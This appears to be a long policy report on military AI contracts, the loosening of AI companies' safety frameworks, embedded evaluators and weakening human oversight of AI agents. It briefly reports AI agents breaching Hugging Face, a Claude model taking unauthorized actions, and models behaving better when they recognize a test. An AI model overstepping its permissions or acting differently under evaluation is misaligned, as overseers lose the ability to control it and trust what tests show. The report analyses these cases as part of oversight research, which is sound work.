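The government's argument starts from a principle that Anthropic accepts. Amodei acknowledged in a public statement that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. If every supplier set its own limits, the rules of war would depend partly on which company had won the last contract. In Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, adds a practical worry about the operational uncertainty that arises when a vendor of critical AI "reserves control over lawful military uses".

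Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to a limit. A commander under missile attack could not work that way. If Michael's account is accurate, the department had good reason to reject those terms.

But the principle that elected officials should decide is a reason to buy from another vendor. Hegseth said he had many others, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move off Claude. The principle does not explain why the department needed to bar contractors from using Claude for unrelated work. It also supports a decision by Congress as much as one by the secretary. Congress has not decided whether the military may use AI for either of the disputed purposes, and the lawful-use term came from a memo by an appointed official.

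Whether Claude might fail during an operation is mostly a factual question. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot change a deployed model or see what the military types into it. The department and its cloud providers test each new version before anyone uses it. Katsas replied that the department cannot rely forever on models "trapped in amber", and must therefore depend on how Anthropic trains the next one. He is right that training gives a supplier influence, but government lawyers conceded to Lin that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that they argued in her court that AI models are "staggeringly enormous and opaque". If so, the Pentagon should be just as worried about OpenAI's and Google's models.

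### The case for a supplier's limits

Anthropic's two limits rest on different kinds of claims. The limit on weapons rests mainly on a claim about the product's reliability. Anthropic knows more than its customers about how Claude fails, and it can set this limit without usurping their authority, just as an elevator manufacturer can post a maximum load without usurping the building owner's. If reliability is the only reason for the limit, Anthropic should remove it once tests show that a model is reliable enough.

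The need for a limit on surveillance depends on whether existing law is adequate. The ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, argued in a brief that it does not adequately protect Americans when the government applies AI to its huge stores of data. For example, agencies can buy phone location records from commercial brokers without a warrant. A team of analysts could use such records to follow a few hundred people, but an AI system might follow millions, and a promise to stay within the law would not prevent that.

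The Pentagon replied that it issues only lawful orders, according to JURIST's *US District Judge blocks government ban on Anthropic AI* (2026). It also said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports. The first answer doesn't address Anthropic's objection, which was about legal uses. The second may be sincere, but a later defense secretary could change the policy without telling anyone.

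The gap in the law is real, but a contract is a poor way to fill it. Anthropic could not enforce its limits technically or directly see how the department used Claude, so it would normally have learned of a violation only if someone told it. When an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation, reportedly the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Michael cited the question as a reason to distrust the company. Amodei had already told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use. Suppliers have to ask questions to oversee how their products are used, but they may now lose contracts for asking.

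Competition weakened the limits further, since the Pentagon had a replacement by that evening. Anthropic's refusal put the terms of military AI contracts on the public record, but it did not stop the department from seeking the same uses from another supplier. The appeals court ruling may do more lasting damage to oversight. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". If the ruling stands, refusing will be riskier for other suppliers.

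### Fewer testers and investigators

If suppliers do not set the limits, much depends on the department's own checks. Hegseth has cut two of the offices that perform them.

The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees realistic tests of major weapons and reports the results to Congress. Congress created it in 1983 so that someone other than the officials buying a weapon would judge whether it worked. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 staff to 46 (30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive) and ended its contractor support. He argued that the office duplicated other work and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

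The office duplicates some of the testing that the armed services do themselves, but the services want their weapons approved, and the office exists to be independent of them. AI also makes its work harder. Testers can learn a good deal about how a conventional missile will perform by firing a few dozen, but software that recognizes targets in a desert may fail in a snow-covered town. Directive 3000.09 still requires rigorous testing, but the office now has half as many people to judge whether a test was rigorous. This is erosion by the strict definition, because Congress will receive less independent information.

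Other staff study what happens after weapons are used. In 2022 the Pentagon began a program to prevent and investigate civilian deaths. About 200 people worked on it across the military, including about 30 at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Former staff estimate that cuts since early 2025 have eliminated about 90 percent of that work. Congress had written the center into law, so Hegseth could not simply abolish it.

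These investigators matter more as weapons become more autonomous. A pilot who bombs the wrong house may make a mistake that nobody repeats, but if a software update causes a drone to mistake farm trucks for rocket launchers, every drone with that update could make the same mistake. One strike report would probably not reveal the cause, so investigators have to compare many of them.

### A new command and an unwritten treaty

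While these offices shrink, the Pentagon is building a headquarters to expand its use of autonomous weapons. On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star officer. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that an internal memo of November 30 sets October 1, 2027, as the date for initial operations. Officials are to consult Congress about the command's powers by December 31 and choose a commander by January 7. None of the milestones Vincent describes concerns testing or human judgment.

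Buying drones in bulk need not reduce oversight, and one headquarters could be easier for Congress to question than dozens of separate programs. Creating the command also requires a law, so legislators could add conditions. But the memo says that if Congress does not pass the legislation, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

Other governments have been trying to agree on common limits since 2013, in UN talks under a treaty on conventional weapons. Those talks work by consensus, so one country can block a result. On November 21, 2026, governments in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write the text, but governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States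 had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

The agreement is progress after 13 years of discussion, but it does not yet restrict any weapon. Even a binding text would apply only to countries that joined it. Inspectors would struggle to verify compliance, because a drone that needs a person's approval to fire may look identical to one that does not, and a software update could remove the need for approval. If both schedules hold, the American command will have been operating for about a year when the experts finish their draft.

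## How AI companies changed their own safety commitments

Anthropic's contract limits on weapons and surveillance are among the promises AI companies have made about their own conduct. Most leading developers have also published a safety framework describing what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. Several companies loosened their promises in 2025 and early 2026. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators access to their internal work, and Anthropic postponed training its next model.

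### Threshold, test and safeguard

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy named dangerous abilities that a model might acquire, and the company promised to test new models for them and to apply stricter safeguards to any model that had one. If the safeguards were not ready, the company was supposed to wait until they were.

One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concerns chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. The main safeguards are classifiers, programs that scan users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material, and protections against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic activated these safeguards in May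 2025.

The weakest part of the policy is the test for whether a model needs the safeguards. When Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy in February 2026, it reported that its models passed most of its quick biology tests. It could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the scores did not prove that a novice could build a weapon with a model's help. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were ambiguous, partly because such trials take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they end. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution.

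### Who can change the promise

AI companies can amend their own safety frameworks, unlike the laws that bind them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the "responsible scaling officer" propose changes to the framework, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors. Anthropic only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may have no chance to object beforehand. By July 2026 it had issued nine versions, five of them that year.

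In 2024, Anthropic finished one round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline, according to its record of past versions (Anthropic, 2026). It then extended the interval to six months. The company disclosed the lapse itself, and its explanation that rushed tests are worse tests is plausible. But a factory that misses a safety inspection cannot double the time between inspections, whereas Anthropic could because it had set its own deadline.

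Legislatures also weaken their rules, as Colorado and the EU did, but they have to vote in public, and opponents can fight the change before it happens. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework but lets them choose the thresholds.

### What happened to the pause

Anthropic's original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. The 2024 version kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, dropped that general commitment. Williams and Freund describe Version 3.0 in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* as the policy's most significant update yet.

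The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one careful developer stops while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet.

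Some of Anthropic's promises to delay remain, but only for "highly capable" models. These are models that could replace the company's whole research staff at competitive cost, or that help to double the pace of AI progress. The table shows what Anthropic promises for these models.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
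| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Delay until its own protections match or exceed theirs |
| A competitor has a better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
| A close race with at least one careless or secretive competitor | No promise to delay |

The situation in the last row is the most likely. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other situations. If it goes ahead largely because rivals would create the danger anyway, the board and the trust must approve the risk report behind the decision.

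On November 10, 2026, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold for faster AI progress, based on what it expected from future models. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic could not train or deploy a model that crossed a similar threshold unless adequate safeguards were in place. Under the July 2026 version, the firmest new duty is an outside review of the company's risk report, which is required only if the published report omits so much that readers cannot judge it.

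In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz lists the commitment to pause among many that Anthropic abandoned. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for rewriting the policy, says such specific commitments were a mistake. Even if he is right, Anthropic employees had told outsiders that the old policy was binding, and some people relied on this when deciding how much to trust the company.

In exchange, Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and must acknowledge each redaction. Under the strict definition of erosion, the public lost a promise it could not enforce and gained some information. Employees' guaranteed access shrank in July, when Anthropic stopped promising the full report to all staff with regular clearance and instead promised it to at least 200 employees.

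### OpenAI's rival clause and Google's weapons pledge

OpenAI added a provision about competitors to its framework ten months before Anthropic did. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's safeguards would also have to remain more protective than the other developer's.

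Those conditions are stricter than many critics acknowledged. If OpenAI honors them, it cannot loosen its safeguards secretly or make them weaker than the rival's. But it can still lower them most of the way to a careless rival's level, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met each condition. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company's leaders approve or reject its safety advisers' recommendations, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. Fortune (2025) also reported criticism that the revision made testing for disinformation risks voluntary.

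In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage, Google listed uses of AI that it would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. The weapons pledge had no threshold or test. On February 4, 2025, Google removed the list and promised instead to use "appropriate human oversight" and due diligence to keep its work in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. In a company blog post, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Google executive James Manyika cited a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead.

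Anyone who found a Google contract to build a weapon could have shown that the company had broken the old pledge. Violations of the new pledge are much harder to identify because it uses "appropriate", the same flexible word that the Pentagon uses in its directive on autonomous weapons.

### Meta's automated reviews

In May 2025 NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of the risk reviews it conducts before changing Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp. Human reviewers used to consider whether a change might violate privacy, harm children or spread dangerous content. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases receive an "instant decision", with a list of requirements to meet before launch.

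Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", would keep human experts for "novel and complex issues", and audited the automated decisions. This division would make sense if Meta could reliably tell which changes are low-risk. NPR's documents showed that Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. The decision also depends on answers from the product team, which wants to launch. A human reviewer can notice a question that the form omits, but an automated system may not.

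### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside testers usually saw only finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Tests of finished models could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual. Apollo had an interest in the argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself.

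In September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, comparing them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. On October 15, the company announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six team members company equipment and a workspace. METR can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto, Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but the company can require it to redact some sensitive details. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) notes that SecureBio and Accenture also work as evaluators, but the company's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

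In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in its statement *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the groups to delay publication.

In a report of November 5, METR used access to Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the speed-up. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied data on computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found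 most informative, so the public cannot check much of METR's argument.

METR could also compare Anthropic's public risk report with the private version. In the public report, published in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The wording was important because a doubling is Anthropic's own threshold, and no outsider could have questioned the wording without seeing the private report.

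Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. The rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify some of its evaluators. Gyges also considers METR understaffed, since the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on the November report for eleven weeks. Most importantly, Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisors.

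The strongest objection is that METR has no authority to enforce anything. It can examine Anthropic's systems better than almost any outsider before it, but that meets only half of the standard that Knowles and Richards set for experts the public can rely on. The auditors that the September accord calls for will also lack enforcement power.

### The delayed training run

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve alignment, which means making the model behave as its developers intend. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no specific incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if safety work has not advanced enough by January.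 As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models.

Anthropic had already stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks that summer, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). The pause followed two incidents that Anthropic reported in late July, including one in which a Claude model took unauthorized actions. Anthropic used the time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the closed environments in which models train. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic therefore held back its own training at least twice within ten months of giving up its general promise to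 do so.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, but the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The two figures measure different things, since a company can lose six weeks on one model while its smaller experiments continue and its competitors keep working. Outsiders never saw Anthropic's original schedule, so they cannot tell how much it gave up, though the METR team may be able to.

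### Why the companies changed course

The companies most often cite competition as their reason for loosening their promises. It appears in Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI's clause and Google's blog post, and it explains those changes well. It explains less of what came later, since Anthropic chose to slow down in November while the race was still close.

Anthropic also argued that it had learned more about the risks. That is a good reason to stop relying on fixed test scores. METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's benchmark scores are growing has a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier rate, which spans the company's threshold of 2. Learning more about the risks is a weaker reason to drop the pause. Anthropic worried that the strongest safeguards might be impossible without government help, and cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security for model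 weights "currently not possible". But the pause was meant for cases where a model is ready before its safeguards are, and without competition, the lack of safeguards would have been a reason to stop.

Politics played some part in these changes. Google dropped its pledge two weeks after President Trump revoked Biden's AI order, and Anthropic listed an "anti-regulatory political climate" among its reasons. Anthropic also published its revised commitments on the day of Hegseth's ultimatum over military use. Despite the suspicious timing, Hegseth was demanding different concessions, and Amodei refused them.

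Alarm, both public and internal, better explains the moves of late 2026. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face incident showed how badly a swarm of agents could behave. He committed to embedded evaluators more than two weeks before the White House accord, so the accord did not cause that decision.

Some critics see self-interest as well. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and questioned whether the industry should police itself at all. The delay did not seem to frighten investors. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, although a newly listed stock can move for many reasons. Amodei himself does not think voluntary action is enough. His November essay, *We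 Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposed laws that would require embedded evaluators and limit the speed of AI development.

He also defends building frontier models as a way to start a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy a leading company's safety practices. Some evidence supports this, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and OpenAI followed Anthropic again with embedded evaluators. But companies also copy each other's exceptions. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic also encourages others to race toward superintelligence, and that its own safety practices are still "woefully inadequate".

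### The people who left

Some employees concluded that they could do no more from inside. Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction. He said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10 percent, but judged current models low-risk. Amodei answers such criticism more broadly in his essays. He accepts that the risks are serious, believes that careful developers can make them "very small", and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

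David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October. According to Digital Market Reports, he called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Outsiders can't easily assess Robinson's criticism, but he was unusually well placed to see the gap between what OpenAI knew and what it published.

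On October 8 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. Departures like Coxon's draw public attention and may make it harder for companies to recruit, but they also weaken one of the few checks the companies have left in place. Anthropic expects employees who read its full risk reports to raise concerns if the public version hides too much, and those most likely to speak up are also the most likely to follow Bengio's advice.

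## Whether people still check what AI systems decide

Most human oversight of AI is routine, such as a recruiter looking at a score, a radiologist looking at a marked scan, or a programmer approving a command. Colorado's new law and Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act depend on people doing this well. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that fewer of the actions of AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks) now go through human approval, and that people often catch very few problems when they are still asked to approve an action.

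### Approving, monitoring and reviewing afterwards

"Human in the loop" can describe several arrangements. A person might approve each action before it happens, such as a coding agent deleting a file. A person might watch the agent run and interrupt if something looks wrong. Or a person might examine the results later, one at a time or in bulk.

Having a person approve each action can prevent harm, but that person must stay attentive at every step. Monitoring takes less attention, but the person has to notice a problem in time to act. Reviewing decisions later can't recall an email that the agent has already sent, but it can reveal patterns that no single case shows, such as a hiring tool's preference for men. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call such review "systemic" oversight when it leads someone to retrain or redesign the system. They argue that effective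 oversight often needs several of these layers at once.

An organization that moves from approval to monitoring can therefore still have oversight, provided someone is really watching and can stop the system in time.

### What users of coding agents do

Coding agents provide the best data, because their developers can count every approval and interruption. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions with Claude, many of them in the company's coding product, Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40 percent.

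Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had switched from approving the agent's actions to monitoring them. That is plausible, but Anthropic concedes that these users may have been doing harder tasks that needed more correction. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1 percent of turns nearly doubled in length in about three months, to more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen closely for that long.

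Anthropic also studied agents that other companies had built on Claude. People seemed to be involved in 73 percent of these agents' actions. This is an upper bound, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes found human involvement where there was none. The share fell from 87 percent for the simplest tasks to 67 percent for the most complex, which are the hardest to check afterwards. However, only 0.8 percent of the actions seemed irreversible.

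By August 2026 Anthropic had concluded that asking users to approve Claude Code's actions was not working. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of permission requests. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier figure of 93 percent. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment, in which a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for what they thought was an ordinary coding study. Partway through, the vendor replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

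An automated check, itself an AI system, blocked 89 percent of the same commands. On August 14 Anthropic made this check, instead of human approval, the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. If the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. In October the company announced it would extend the change to most of its Claude apps.

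The experiment has limits. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer with a real database. Anthropic also benefits commercially when its agents run without interruption. But low stakes alone do not easily explain the decline over a session, because the stakes were equally low at the start.

### What surveys of other organizations show

JumpCloud's *AI Agents Are Entering Critical Workflows. Who's Governing Them?* surveyed 800 IT leaders at American and British organizations with 200 to 2,500 employees. The share requiring human review before high-risk AI actions fell from 40 to 25 percent in six months. The share allowing full autonomy without human review rose from 11 to 26 percent. The most common arrangement, at 44 percent, was automated review after the fact.

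JumpCloud sells software for controlling AI agents, so it gains if companies worry about them. In the headline of its press release, *New Study* (2026), the company claims that most organizations "have abandoned human AI oversight". Yet by its own figures, 60 percent already did not require prior human review in the earlier survey, so most organizations had no such requirement to abandon. The company also warns that the trends are only "directional", because the two surveys differed in their questions and in whom they sampled. The true drop could be much smaller than 15 points.

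Independent figures show people more involved. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 AI systems in use across 26 fields. In 68 percent of them, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74 percent relied mainly on people to judge the results. The study covers only one point in time, 2025, so it can neither confirm nor refute JumpCloud's trend. In hiring, the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80 percent of organizations using AI tools said they rejected nobody without human review. The survey relies on employers' own accounts and does not measure how long a recruiter spends on each rejection.

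### Why a reviewer may catch very little

Automation bias is the best-studied reason people fail to catch AI errors. After seeing a system be right many times, people stop looking for its errors or discount evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but twelve of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from about 80 percent to 20 percent. Very experienced readers were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82 to 46 percent.

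The effect is sometimes smaller. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found clear automation bias in about 7 percent of cases, and AI help improved performance overall. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent but seemed to make its effects worse.

Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Ben Green, an expert on algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, as saying that overseers of AI systems are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, says productivity targets and hierarchy make it sensible for employees to accept what the system decides. Questioning the system takes time that a manager can measure, while an undetected error may never be traced to the person who missed it. Spatola, a social psychologist, also found in his own research that people who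 got used to direct answers from an AI system became worse at spotting even obvious mistakes.

Relying on AI can also erode the skills people need to check its work. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI instead of writing them. She may gradually lose the ability to notice what a contract has left out, which a reviewer needs. The argument is persuasive, but the essay offers no measurement of how quickly this happens. If the argument is right, oversight could look strong in the first year of a system's use, while reviewers still remember how to do the job, and then weaken without any change in the rules.

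Finally, a reviewer may lack the authority to reject an AI system's decision, or may find that authority hard to use. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, argues that AI systems penalize people who can override them, the kind of person the EU's rules call for. In her view, the model determines which corrections count as normal, and a user who makes any others can only start over. She also cites a report that several contractors whom OpenAI paid to grade its models' answers lost their jobs for using AI to do it.

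### A day's work for one reviewer

Suppose software decides 960 benefit claims a day and gets 5 percent of them, or 48, wrong. One official with eight hours to review them all has 30 seconds for each claim. If a careful check takes five minutes, checking every claim carefully would take ten officials.

The table compares three ways to use the one official. It assumes a quick look catches one error in eight, close to the rate in Anthropic's experiment, and a careful check catches four in five. It also assumes the official wrongly reverses 1 percent of the correct decisions she looks at. In the last row, the software marks the 10 percent of its decisions that it rates least certain, and these contain half the errors.

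| What the official does | Time per case | Errors caught | New errors | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skims all 960 claims | 30 seconds | 6 | 9 | 51 |
| Carefully checks 96 at random | 5 minutes | 4 | 1 | 45 |
| Carefully checks the 96 least certain | 5 minutes | 19 | 1 | 30 |

In the first case, the office could truthfully say that a person reviews every decision, but claimants would be better off without her review. The last arrangement leaves 864 claims unreviewed but removes more than a third of the errors.

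These numbers are invented, and the last row depends on software that can detect when it is likely to be wrong. Real systems vary in how much checking they need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's. An agency that buys software on accuracy alone could need about a third more reviewers than it planned for.

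### Experiments with biased advice

Biased recommendations are harder to catch than obvious errors because they usually look like ordinary judgments. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether professionals would resist them. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 members of the public do timed arithmetic and decide how much of a loan to repay. They then trained AI models to predict who had done well. The "fair" models ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" models used both and favored men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

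In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third had advice from a fair model, about a third from a generic one, and the rest had none. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

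The professionals followed the fair and generic models equally often. Without AI, they somewhat favored women. This preference disappeared with the fair model, but the generic model led them to discriminate against women and Italians, even though they could refuse its advice and had been warned about what was wrong with it.

The professionals often went against the AI's advice, though. Even when a model rated one applicant clearly above the other, they chose the higher-rated one only about 55 percent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this reluctance to take a machine's advice algorithm aversion. Most participants would have earned more by following the AI every time, although its advantage may be overstated because the researchers kept no separate data to test the models on. The professionals used the advice too little to benefit from its accuracy, yet they still picked up its prejudices.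 In follow-up interviews, they put their company's interests ahead of their own sense of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

An American experiment found much greater deference. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to pick three of five candidates to interview for a job. Four were equally qualified, two of them white and two Asian, Black or Hispanic. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates without AI, but followed severely biased recommendations about 90 percent of the time. One intervention reduced the bias by 13 percent.

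The difference between 55 and 90 percent is probably partly due to how the experiments were designed. Wilson's participants had no good reason to prefer one qualified candidate to another, so following the AI seemed to have no downside. The European professionals saw real differences between applicants and had money at stake. Neither experiment took place in a hiring department, where a recruiter might know the job better but have less time. Still, people in both studies adopted the bias of the system they were supposed to check, which is a problem for laws that rely on people to remove that bias.

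### Green's objection, and the replies

Green surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies require. He also argues that requiring oversight makes it easier to adopt a bad system. An agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the official who has the final say, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that official.

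New York's hiring law shows how this can work outside government. An employer can avoid a bias audit by claiming that its recruiters have the main say. The recruiters' review then replaces an audit that could have found discrimination, and experiments suggest that their review probably won't find it.

Green would put the burden on institutions. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it, show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and submit both for public approval. This would slow many uses and rule out some, which is partly intended. The proposal's weakness is that institutions also neglect their duties, as New York City did when it barely enforced its own law.

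Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm, but they think oversight can work under the right conditions. They say an overseer needs relevant expertise, enough time, information about the risks to look for, the understanding to recognize a problem, and the power to act on it. They would judge oversight by whether it reduces harm rather than by whether a person is present. The World Economic Forum proposes that rules should require a demonstrated ability to override the system, and that professionals should regularly practice without AI, as pilots practice flying without autopilot.

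An organization could cheaply test its reviewers by planting known errors among real cases, much as Anthropic's vendor planted a dangerous command, and counting how many they catch. Colorado's law requires a trained reviewer who does not default to the system's output, but a company that never plants errors will have trouble knowing whether its reviewers are defaulting to it.

Redesigning the review process can measurably improve it. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked whether cases met the legal requirements for a default judgment, a ruling against someone who has not answered a lawsuit. When an AI assistant pointed them to the relevant passages, their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, and they made 62 percent fewer errors on one requirement, the balance of the debt. They also worked 24 to 34 percent faster, depending on the requirement.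 Reviewers could verify the passages in seconds, whereas with only a score they would have to trust it or start from scratch. Spatola cites research that similarly found that explanations reduce overreliance only when checking them is easier than doing the task unaided.

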